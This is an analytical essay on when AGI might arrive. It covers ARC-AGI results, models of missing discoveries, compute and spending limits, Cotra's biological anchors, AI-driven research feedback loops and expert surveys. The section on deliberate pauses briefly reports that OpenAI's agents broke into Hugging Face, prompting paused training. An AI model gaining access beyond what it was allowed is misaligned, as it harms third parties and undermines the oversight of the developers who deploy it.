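In *The Next Decade in AI*, Gary Marcus (2020) argued that networks which learn statistical patterns would never be robust without what he and Ernest Davis call deep understanding. He proposed combining neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, a large store of knowledge, and a way to reason about how a situation changes. Many researchers have some sympathy with this. Of the people who answered AAAI's questions on reasoning, 62% thought symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of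 a system with human-level reasoning.

Current systems partly fit Marcus's description, because an LLM that writes and runs a program is using symbols and rules. If that counts as his hybrid, one of the discoveries he asked for already exists as a software tool. If he meant that the symbols must be part of the model itself, current systems still lack them, but it is less clear that AGI needs them.

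### ARC-AGI and the learning of new tasks

Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure how well a system learns tasks it hasn't practised. In the first version, from 2019, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Version 2 keeps the format but uses harder rules, often several at once. Version 3 replaces the grids with small video games that have no instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by playing.

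| Version | Released | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2019 | About 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 98% (Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2026) |
| 2 | March 2025 | Under 5% (best model at release) | 77% (Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026) |
| 3 | March 2026 | 0.50% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

People can solve every game in version 3. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, measured Claude Opus 5 at 30.16% in July 2026, about halfway through the rise. It published the latest figure in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), along with a second score of 99.9% for the same model on the same day.

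The two scores come from different harnesses, the software that shows the model each screen and passes its moves back to the game. Astra scored 62.7% on ARC Prize's Standard harness, which works the same way for every developer's model and is therefore the fair basis for comparison with earlier results. It scored 99.9% on ARC Prize's Provider Adapter harness, which let it use OpenAI's own features for managing the record of a long session. The extra 37 points therefore come from the change of harness, not from progress over time. They suggest that Astra's trouble on the Standard harness was often keeping track of what it had found out, and that good record-keeping can make up for a lack of lasting memory, at least for the length of a game.

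In October 2025, Bouchard proposed almost exactly this test, suggesting that asking an LLM to play a video game it had never seen would show how badly LLMs generalize. Five months later, the best score on ARC Prize's unseen games was 0.50%, which would have supported the point, but six months after that the best score no longer supported it.

This quick rise counts against the view that learning new tasks is decades away. If developers achieved it by extending existing methods, the ability didn't need a new discovery. If they did make a discovery, it took them very little time. But much of the gain may instead come from practice on similar games, as Chollet's complaint about repaired prompts would suggest. Although the test games were unfamiliar, developers knew what kind to expect.

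Chollet meant a high score on the tests to show one step of progress, not to prove that a system is AGI. He has said AGI will have arrived when people can no longer invent tasks that are easy for ordinary humans and hard for AI. By that standard, version 3 was evidence that AGI had not arrived by March 2026, even though Gemini 3.1 Pro had just solved most of version 2. OpenAI has since announced that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3", but ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI.

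It has become harder to invent tests that last, though. Version 1 held out for about five years and version 2 for about one.

### How long discoveries take

Suppose AGI needs *k* discoveries that nobody has made yet. If each builds on the one before and takes *w* years on average, the total wait averages *kw* years.

Three past advances give a rough estimate of *w*. In 2012 a deep neural network won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind LLMs. In 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning model. The gaps between these advances are five and seven years, so *w* is about six. Fifty years then corresponds to about eight missing discoveries, and a hundred years to about seventeen.

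The timing of discoveries is unpredictable, so the table models them as random events with an average wait of six years. The last column instead covers the case where researchers work on every problem at once and each problem takes six years on average.

| Discoveries missing | Median wait, one after another | Chance of having them all within 20 years | Median wait, all at once |
|---|---|---|---|
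| 1 | 4 years | 96% | 4 years |
| 3 | 16 years | 65% | 9 years |
| 5 | 28 years | 24% | 12 years |
| 8 | 46 years | 2% | 15 years |
| 17 | 100 years | Under 0.01% | 19 years |

None of the sceptics discussed here names eight. Marcus's programme has four parts. Bouchard has listed six unsolved research problems: planning in nested steps, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalization and reliability. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, AAAI's panel identified five weaknesses: long-term planning, continual learning, memory for events, causal reasoning and interaction with the real world. Although Ruthenis is as dismissive of LLMs as any of the others, he thinks only a few more insights are needed and guesses that AGI is 5 to 15 years away.

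The number of discoveries needed could be smaller or larger than the number of weaknesses. A good method for continual learning might also improve planning and reliability, since a system that learned from its mistakes would make fewer of them. On the other hand, a single weakness such as causal reasoning could need three separate advances. Still, the most natural estimate from a list of five or six weaknesses is a wait of up to about 36 years, or less if researchers can work on them in parallel.

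The parallel case is probably too optimistic. Six years is the average for the whole field, so giving each of eight problems its own six-year average assumes that the field will initially make discoveries eight times as fast as before. More researchers and money might provide some of that speedup. If they provided enough for every missing discovery to have its own six-year average, a median wait of fifty years would require about 2,900 missing discoveries.

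#### One very hard discovery

A long timeline could be right even if only one discovery is missing, provided it is hard enough. Scott Alexander's 2026 Astral Codex Ten post *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues against a long timeline, but it gives useful dates for the landmarks on the way to today's LLMs: neural networks in the 1950s, networks with several layers in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots in 2022 and reasoning models in 2024. The gaps average under five years since 2010 but more than fourteen since 1967, because 43 years passed between networks with several layers and modern deep learning. At fourteen years each, three or four discoveries would take about fifty years, and sceptics do name that many.

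Alexander accepts, for the sake of argument, that LLMs can't become AGI, but he disputes that AGI must therefore be far away. He estimates the wait with Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb under which something that has lasted *n* years will probably last about *n* more. The transformer is nine years old, so he expects an advance of that size in another nine years. He dates deep learning to 2010, so he expects an advance as large as that in another sixteen. LeCun expects AGI to use deep learning in some other form, so his position requires something like the transformer-sized advance. Marcus's position may require one as large as deep learning.

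Alexander points out that the chance of an early surprise is substantial. He puts a 25% chance on an advance as big as LLMs within three years, and the same chance on one as big as deep learning within five. These figures follow from the version of the rule in which, after *n* years, the chance of waiting longer than *t* more years is *n*/(*n* + *t*). Like Laplace's rule of succession, this version uses only elapsed time, and it has the same very wide spread.

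That spread also gives Ng's estimate some support. The same formula gives a 25% chance that the next advance as big as LLMs takes more than 27 years, and a 25% chance that one as big as deep learning takes more than 48. Someone who is sure that AGI needs a single advance as big as deep learning should therefore see roughly a 25% chance that it arrives after 2072, the near end of Ng's range. Alexander treats Lindy's Law as an upper bound on the wait, because there are many more AI researchers than there used to be and AI systems will increasingly help them. If he is right, the chance of a long wait is lower, but he doesn't say by how much.

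We can't tell from past examples how hard the next idea will be to find. In *Foom and Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes, who researches brain-like AI, considers the objection that someone would already have found a much better kind of AI if one existed. He concedes that very profitable technologies rarely appear suddenly, years after people could have built them, but cites Bitcoin and wheeled suitcases as exceptions. These examples show that people can overlook a simple, feasible idea for decades, which makes both a sudden breakthrough and a very long wait more plausible.

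#### From a discovery to a working system

Bouchard's forecast relies less on the wait for a new idea than on the time that idea would need to grow into AGI. Bouchard puts the chance of AGI by 2032 at well under 0.1%. At a rate of one discovery every six years, AGI would have to need seven missing discoveries in a row for the wait alone to make the chance that low. Bouchard's list of six problems comes close to that, if each needs a separate discovery. The 2025 post instead argues that even a new paradigm found soon would be extremely unlikely to become AGI within seven years.

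Byrnes replied under the post that LLMs had made comparable progress, going from the subject of a paper or two in 2018 to passing almost any written exam seven years later. He added that a new paradigm could develop even faster because far more computing power and better software are now available. Bouchard answered that LLMs hadn't become AGI in those seven years. If they did so within another two to seven, as people with short timelines expect, their full development would take nine to fourteen years. Another commenter doubted that much of today's software would suit a different kind of AI.

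Bouchard's answer is a good argument against a seven-year forecast, but it gives less support to a fifty-year one. Even with fourteen years allowed for development, a fifty-year wait requires six discoveries in sequence at the recent rate. Bouchard's list is long enough only if each problem needs its own discovery and researchers can't work on them in parallel. Alexander thinks development will be much shorter. He argues that the five years from the transformer to ChatGPT were spent mostly on building larger models, and that companies already have the computing power to train a new kind of model at full size.

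He also expects companies to start looking seriously only when LLMs stop improving. They would then spend a few months trying ideas researchers had already proposed, find one that worked, and continue from the point where LLMs had stalled. This is the weakest part of his case. The ideas behind modern deep learning were also available for decades, but produced little until there was enough data and computing power. If the next paradigm depends on something companies don't yet have, such as years of recorded experience from robots, a few months of trying ideas won't be enough.

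## Whether the pace can last

Progress since Ng's letter has relied on computing power, money and research staff that multiply every year. None of them can keep multiplying for decades. If their growth slows before AGI arrives, progress may become much slower. But AI systems have started to do some of the research that improves AI, which could maintain the pace or even raise it. Projecting today's pace far into the future assumes that these two effects will roughly cancel out.

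### Limits on compute

Epoch AI estimates that the amount of calculation used to train the largest models, called training compute, grows about fivefold a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a rate of four- to fivefold a year since 2010. At fivefold a year, compute would grow 3,125-fold (5⁵) in five years. If budgets stopped growing and only the chips improved, compute might grow 1.4-fold a year (an illustrative figure), and the same increase would take about 24 years (ln 3,125 / ln 1.4).

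| Growth in compute per year | Years to multiply it 3,125-fold |
|---|---|
| 5x | 5 |
| 3x | 7 |
| 2x | 12 |
| 1.4x | 24 |
| 1.2x | 44 |

Models would keep improving at the usual rate until growth in compute slowed, so someone who saw only the fast years would have no warning of the wait ahead.

In 2025, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, expected leading companies to be able to afford training runs of about $10 billion by 2028. Scaling up tenfold from there would take hundreds of billions of dollars, and another tenfold would take trillions. Spending can't grow this fast for long, because a company that spent $10 billion and then tripled its spending every year would be spending more than $2 trillion a year five years later.

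Chip supply is a separate limit. The world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If the largest training run grows fivefold a year, its share of that capacity rises by half each year. At that rate, a run that starts with 2% of the world's AI chips would need all of them in a little over nine years. Todd thought TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer of the leading AI chips, could comfortably make five times as many as it did then, but that fifty times as many would be a huge challenge.

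He also estimated that AI chips would use at least 4% of American electricity by 2028, so a further tenfold increase would take 40%. Power stations and data centres need sites and permits, and neighbours have begun to object. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in The Economist that local opposition ended at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

Some researchers think better algorithms mostly let a model learn more from the same text, in which case a shortage of new text matters less. Others think much of what is counted as algorithmic progress comes from better data. Companies can remove bad text from a training set only once, but they can keep producing practice problems, and AI systems can help write them.

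The supply of researchers is also finite. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025, and two more tenfold increases would bring it to 300,000.

### AGI by about 2030, or a slowdown

Todd concluded that the world would either have AGI by around 2030 or see progress slow significantly. He argued that a breakthrough is most likely while compute and research effort are growing fastest. He expected that growth to last until at least 2028 and to slow between then and 2032. The chance of reaching AGI in any given year would therefore peak around the end of the decade and then fall. He gave the two outcomes roughly equal odds, but said his estimate could be anywhere from 30% to 80% depending on the day.

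The argument gives Ng's estimate conditional support. Anyone who thinks current methods will fall short in the next few years has good reason to expect a long wait afterwards, even if progress looks rapid until 2030. But Todd was mainly concerned with AI that can contribute to AI research, which is a much less demanding standard than Ng's. And "slow" could mean anything from a few extra years to a century.

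Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, offer a way to put numbers on it. They start from two assumptions about METR's time horizon, *Y*. The horizon depends on training compute *C* multiplied by algorithmic efficiency *A*, which measures how much a company gets out of each calculation:

*Y* = *F*(*AC*).

Algorithmic efficiency improves through experiments, which themselves take compute, *E*:

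d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) *E*^λ.

The exponent β accounts for ideas becoming harder to find, and λ determines how much additional experiments help. When *E* grows steadily, the growth rate of *A* settles at λ/β times the growth rate of *E*. Slower growth in compute therefore slows progress in two ways, through smaller training runs and fewer experiments. Since both compute and the time horizon grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, Whitfill and colleagues conclude that the two growth rates are proportional, so if compute growth halves, growth in the time horizon halves too.

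Whitfill and colleagues checked part of this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share the same training methods. The time horizon rose with compute roughly as the theory predicts over about four orders of magnitude, though it levelled off somewhat at the top of that range. They don't consider the result decisive.

Whitfill and colleagues then used OpenAI's projection of its spending, in which growth in compute slows from about 2028. A model with a 50% chance of completing a month-long task would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and one with an 80% chance would arrive seven years later than the trend suggests. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them happens during the slowdown. Horizons have since grown faster than the seven-month doubling they started from, so their dates may be too late, but the proportional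 rule can be applied to newer figures.

In spring 2026 the best model was about seven doublings short of a 2,000-hour horizon, or one working year. If compute growth had dropped from 5x to 1.4x a year at that point, each doubling would have taken 4.8 times as long. A doubling time of four months would have become 19 months, and one of seven months would have become 33, putting the working-year horizon 11 to 20 years away. Putting it fifty years away would require compute growth to fall to between 8% and 14% a year, less than better chips alone have been providing. A shortage of compute could easily turn a two-year forecast into a twenty-year one, but Ng's range requires a further obstacle, such as the need for a discovery that hasn't been made yet or a definition of AGI that demands much more than long software tasks.

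### Ord's case for slowing from 2027

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that companies are already switching to less efficient ways of using compute. Until about 2024, most gains came from pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. Recent gains have come more from reinforcement learning and from having models generate more reasoning before they answer.

Reinforcement learning was cheap to scale up at first because it was a small part of the total cost of training. Suppose, with invented figures, that pre-training costs $100 million and reinforcement learning $1 million. Multiplying the reinforcement learning cost by 100 raises the total from $101 million to $200 million. Multiplying it by 100 again raises the total to $10.1 billion, about 50 times as much. Ord estimated in October 2025 that companies had already scaled up reinforcement learning about a millionfold while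 at most doubling the total cost of training. They can't repeat that in the foreseeable future.

Longer thinking has a different drawback, which is that the user pays for it every time the model runs. A company can spread the cost of training over all its customers, but not the cost of thinking time. According to the introduction to *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, the cost of the tasks AI agents can do may be growing even faster than the length of those tasks.

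In a comment on the same thread in February 2026, Ord predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+" and only a little in 2026. He thought METR's horizons might keep rising anyway, since a test that ignores cost doesn't measure how much more companies are paying for each result. So the steady benchmark gains of 2026 don't contradict his prediction. He also claims only that scaling might matter perhaps half as much as before. Halving the speed of progress would double the years remaining, which would move a forecast from 2032 to 2038, still well before 2072.

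### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra made the best-known forecast based on compute. Open Philanthropy asked her in 2020 to estimate when human-level AI would arrive, as Scott Alexander recounts in *Biological Anchors*. She estimated how much compute training such a system would take, how much was available, and how fast the gap was closing.

She estimated the required amount from comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. One anchor is the total number of calculations a human brain does while a person grows up. If a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ calculations a second, a common but very uncertain estimate, it does about 10²⁴ in thirty years. OpenAI used about 10²³ to train GPT-3, the best language model of 2020.

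Machines learn much less efficiently than children, so other anchors are estimates of the compute needed to train a neural network about as powerful as a brain. That amount depends on how long the network has to work before it gets feedback. If feedback comes after a year instead of a second, each lesson takes about 30 million times as much compute. The most demanding anchor is the total number of calculations done by every animal brain during evolution. Cotra gave each anchor a weight and combined them into a probability distribution for the compute needed.

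To turn an amount into a date, she used *effective compute*, which is compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If the requirement is *N* times what is available and effective compute grows by a factor *G* each year, the wait is

ln *N* / ln *G*.

Her best guess was a median year of about 2050 for AI with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, and an 18% chance of it by 2036. More conservative assumptions moved the median to 2090, which is within Ng's range. In 2022 she moved her median to about 2040, and said the change came more from further thought and conversation than from events in the world.

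Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares Cotra's inputs with later data that John Crox compiled from Epoch AI. Cotra expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Her estimates of spending and chip prices were close. Most of the error came from algorithmic efficiency, which she expected to improve by 30% a year but which tripled each year.

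That 30% rested mainly on a single study of image recognition, in which the compute needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. Cotra thought progress towards a much broader goal would be slower, so she lowered the figure. She warned that she had spent the least time on this input. Later work, however, found that progress is faster on hard tasks, where researchers haven't yet used up the easy improvements.

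Alexander describes the gap as about twelve orders of magnitude. The table shows how much the growth rate matters if it stays constant, though Cotra's model did not assume a constant rate.

| Algorithmic efficiency improves by | Effective compute grows by | Years to cover a factor of 10¹² | Date, counting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% a year (Cotra) | 3.6x | 22 | 2042 |
| 68% a year (the image study, unreduced) | 4.7x | 18 | 2038 |
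| 200% a year (Epoch AI) | 10.7x | 12 | 2032 |

Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which added AI's help with AI research, had a median of 2043. When Crox put the newer inputs into it, the result was 2030.

The corrected date is open to the same objection as the original, because it assumes that growth of 10.7x a year will continue. If that growth lasts only until 2028, compute then grows 1.4x a year, and algorithms keep improving threefold a year, effective compute reaches the 10¹² mark around 2034. If algorithmic progress also slows, to 30% a year, the date is about 2043. If, in addition, AGI needs a million times more compute than Cotra's central requirement, it is about 2066. Cotra's framework can therefore produce a date close to Ng's range, but only with pessimistic assumptions for every input.

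Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organization Apollo Research, thought the model was overconfident because it treated inputs such as algorithmic progress as single numbers instead of ranges. The criticism looks right in hindsight, since the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as many forecasters now expect. A range wide enough to include the true rate of algorithmic progress would also have left the much later dates possible.

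### AI that speeds up AI research

If AI systems can find better algorithms themselves, progress depends less on hiring more people or building more data centres. Better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models do more research, which produces better algorithms. This loop doesn't necessarily accelerate, because each improvement may also make the next one harder to find.

Cunningham and colleagues, nine economists, worked out when it would. They call progress *self-sustaining* if it would keep speeding up with no growth in human staff or compute. Imagine that algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%. The loop sustains itself if the extra research this makes possible eventually raises efficiency by more than another 1%. The condition is

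*r* × *e* × *c* > 1.

- *r* is the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1% more research effort. Efficiency has tripled each year while research inputs have also roughly tripled, so they set *r* at about 1.
- *c* is how much capability rises with algorithmic efficiency. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, they estimate that multiplying efficiency by 2.7 adds 6.5 points.
- *e* is how much research effort rises for each extra point on the index. Almost no direct evidence exists for this one.

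With these values, *e* has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so a model one point better than its predecessor would have to make a company's research more than about 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated the actual figure from a survey in which Anthropic's staff said Claude made them four times as productive. The index had risen 16 points since early 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point, which puts the strength of the loop at a little under 0.6, short of the required 1. Cunningham's team thinks the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the loop even weaker.

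Under this model, a loop of 0.6 eventually multiplies the effect of new staff and chips on algorithms by 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5. But it only multiplies growth that comes from outside the loop, so progress slows when hiring and chip production slow. Below the threshold, the length of the fast period therefore still depends on the limits on compute.

The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and the benefit probably didn't arrive evenly. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, each of those points would have been worth 19%, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the figure to be rising. In a note for METR (2026), two of them say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a similar condition from a "reproduction number", like the one epidemiologists use for infections, and points out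 that this number can pass 1 before anyone sees progress accelerate.

An acceleration could also end quickly. If training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them, then even eliminating that process's compute use would only double overall efficiency. Experiments could be a bottleneck too, since an AI researcher with many ideas still needs chips to test them. Some algorithmic improvements may help only in larger training runs, in which case even very good automated research would still have to wait for data centres.

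The loop might also speed up only part of what AGI requires. A computer can score attempts to find faster training methods, but not judgement or learning on the job. Cunningham and colleagues consider it plausible that AI will accelerate on narrow, checkable tasks before broader ones. A narrow system could still happen to find a method for continual learning, but if it didn't, AI research could speed up greatly while AI still lacked nearly all the abilities Ng lists as missing.

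### Evidence from inside the companies

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* predicted that substantial automation of AI research would probably begin once horizons reached tens of hours. The best models are now near that point. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from writing code by hand, to copying short pieces from a chatbot, to having agents write and edit whole files.

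In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. The 26% figure is hard to interpret because people still supervise this work and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, but the rise in six months is still striking.

If Claude took over 26% of the work and nothing else changed, the same staff would get 1/(1 − 0.26), or 1.35, times as much done. Claude would have to do half of the work to double their output this way. Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. METR's assessment in October put the company at nearly twice its earlier pace, which is compatible with that finding but well above 1.35 times. Either Claude also speeds up work that people lead, or more compute and staff explain part of the gain.

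OpenAI's use of AI in research has grown just as abruptly. Willison (2026) describes a company chart showing that the median researcher's daily spending on AI rose from almost nothing in February to about $150 in June and $600 in late August. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), Ramez Naam asks what this activity has produced. He reads OpenAI's chart of real research tasks as flat, whereas an explosion should have made it rise steeply.

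Naam's objection is strong against the claim that a runaway loop is already under way. The Epoch index supports him, since it has stayed close to its earlier trend. His objection is weaker as a forecast. OpenAI's agents did improve on tasks of two to four hours, so how much progress one sees depends on which tasks and success rates one looks at. Research done in August also takes months to show up in a released model.

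METR ran a more controlled test using a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder reported that 82 improvements, made mostly through human effort, had already made training 33 times faster. METR estimated that each further 1% gain in speed took people about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500. It gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve an already highly optimized version, and they made only small contributions. This was a hard place to start because the easy gains were gone, but a self-sustaining loop would have to keep producing gains under the same conditions.

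AI could make up for most of a sharp slowdown in compute growth by doubling the rate of algorithmic progress. Compute now grows about 5x a year and algorithmic efficiency about 3x, which together make 15x. If compute growth fell to 1.4x, algorithmic efficiency would have to grow nearly 11x a year to keep the total at 15x. In doublings per year, that is a little over twice its current rate. The faster progress would have to be sustained while compute for experiments grew much more slowly. Neither Anthropic's figures nor OpenAI's show such a speedup yet, though it no longer looks remote in light of them.

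### Deliberate pauses

Companies can also slow down by choice, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI stopped part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models until it was confident in additional safeguards. Days later, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

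These pauses delay individual companies by weeks or months, and cancelling a release delays public access more than it delays research. Pauses alone would stretch a ten-year path to fifty years only if every leading developer stopped work for four years out of every five. A lasting limit on the size of training runs could more plausibly add decades, because it would hold back experiments as well as the models themselves.

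## What surveys and forecasters expect, and how they have done

Most professional AGI forecasters and people who build AI systems expect AGI sooner than Ng does, but many think there is a substantial chance he is right. Answers from a large expert panel in 2026 imply roughly a one-in-three chance that AGI will not arrive by 2072, the early end of his range. How much to trust such estimates depends on how people made them and how accurate similar forecasts have been.

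### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, inviting people who had recently published at leading conferences or in leading journals. It asks when they expect *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It tells respondents to ignore tasks that inherently call for a human, such as serving on a jury, to consider whether machines could do the work rather than whether anyone would use them, and to assume that science continues without major disruption.

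| Survey | Respondents | Even chance of HLMI by | Even chance of full automation of labour by | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The first three rows follow *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). The forecast HLMI date hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier over the next year, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. The 2023 survey covered six publication venues instead of two, but researchers from the new venues answered much like the others, so adding venues doesn't explain the shift.

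Ng wrote his letter between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when 2072 was only 12 years later than the researchers' date. By December 2024 the gap was 30 years.

AI Impacts published the December 2024 results only in September 2026. The survey went to 19,874 people and about 10% replied, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less, and this may have made the forecast dates later. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the opposite concern, that surveys like these overrepresent people who are optimistic about the field. The answers are also old, since respondents gave them two months before the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a time horizon of one hour.

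To produce these dates, AI Impacts takes the three pairs of a year and a probability that each respondent gives, fits a smooth curve to them, averages the curves across respondents, and finds the year in which the average reaches 50%. The dates are therefore not the answers of a typical researcher. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement calls.

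The format of the question also affects the forecasts. Half of the 2023 respondents gave the years by which they thought HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving, and their combined answers put the 50% chance 17 years away. The other half gave probabilities for fixed numbers of years ahead, and their combined answers put the 50% chance 34 years away. AI Impacts doesn't know which format is more accurate, so it weights them equally.

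### A gap of 69 years

The last two columns of the table come from a differently worded question about nearly the same thing. *Full automation of labour* means that for every occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than people. In 2023, respondents gave HLMI an even chance by 2047 and full automation of labour an even chance by 2116. The first date is 25 years before Ng's range begins, and the second is near its end.

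If occupations consist of tasks, a machine that can do every task can do every occupation, so full automation should not come later than HLMI. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, with 1,714 people answering about HLMI and 774 about occupations, so differences between the two groups are unlikely to explain the gap in their forecasts.

The 2024 preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors* suggests several other explanations. People asked about occupations first had to estimate dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job likely to be among the last automated. They most often named jobs in computer and mathematical work, the category that includes their own. Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded them of obstacles. They may also have included physical work that they overlooked when thinking about tasks, or imagined employers actually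 replacing people despite the instruction not to. Also, only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue undisrupted.

Grace and colleagues don't know which explanation is right. Whatever the explanation, the wording moved the answer so far that most respondents can't have held a firm view of when machines will match people at everything. The true uncertainty is therefore wider than either date suggests. The geometric mean of the two waits, 24 and 93 years, is 47 years, which would put AGI in about 2070. That is close to Ng's lower figure, but only because of an arbitrary choice of average. The same calculation on the December 2024 answers gives about 2061.

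The dates from the two questions have both moved earlier in each survey since 2022, and the gap between them has shrunk by nearly half.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys experts and *superforecasters* through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The experts include computer scientists, people who work at AI companies, economists and policy researchers. Superforecasters are people with unusually accurate records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) cites research showing that superforecasters stay accurate over several years, and reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the early surveys.

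The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's AGI forecasts from April and May 2026. AGI here meant an AI system on sale to customers that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If so, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047 on the same condition.

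The 2050 date applies only to futures in which AGI arrives this century. Multiplying by 80% gives a rough overall forecast:

| By the end of | If AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

This leaves 40% for 2050 to 2100 and 20% for later or never. The panel's unconditional median is about 2057, several years later than the median people usually quote. The conversion is approximate because it multiplies the median answers to separate questions.

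If we spread the last 20 percentage points before 2100 evenly, the chance of AGI by 2072 is about 64%. Another 16% falls between 2072 and 2100, and an unknown part of the remaining 20% falls before 2122. On these figures, the chance that AGI arrives within Ng's range of 2072 to 2122 is between 16% and 36%.

Ng's definition would probably make the dates later, because it includes driving a truck and does not allow a machine to fail at a tenth of the tasks. The panel's definition is stricter in one respect, since it requires a machine to beat nine in ten professionals, while Ng requires only that it do what a human can.

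The experts also disagreed widely, which a median doesn't show. When the panel estimated the chance that by 2040 AI would solve or help solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, a quarter of the experts gave at least 81% and another quarter gave 30% or less.

#### Bouchard's objections

In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), Bouchard criticized an earlier question. In 2025, panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030 and considered which would best match reality. Even in the slow scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots could make coffee and load a dishwasher. Bouchard argued that starting the scale this high nudges people towards faster forecasts, and that the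 slowest option should have been close to stagnation.

A researcher on the project replied that people only had to choose the closest match, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already happened. But a panelist can understand the instructions and still treat the middle option as the sensible one. Bouchard is right that measuring the effect requires trying a second version of the question.

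Bouchard also found that the institute had asked what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030, but reported the answers as probabilities. A forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. The institute corrected its report in December 2025.

Neither objection applies directly to the 2026 AGI forecast, which used no scenarios and had participants give a probability. But that forecast depends on a future majority agreeing that AGI exists. If experts keep disagreeing about definitions, as Ng and Huang do, that agreement could come years after the system is built.

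### Which dates moved

Over 2025 and 2026 the best-known individual forecasts changed direction.

| Forecaster | Event | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Later: from 2027 to the end of 2029 | Earlier |
| Eli Lifland | The same | Later: from 2031 to 2035 | Earlier |
| Metaculus | First general AI system | Later: from 2031 to about 2033 | Slightly earlier: October 2032 |
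| Demis Hassabis | AGI | Five to ten years away (December) | Earlier: 2028 or 2029 |

Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, and Lifland belong to the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. By then, Kokotajlo's median was already 2028. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that the team kept 2027 because he still considered it the most likely year. A median is later than the most likely year when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. Longterm Wiki notes that several newspapers later compared the team's earlier most likely year with its new median, which made the delay look larger than it was.

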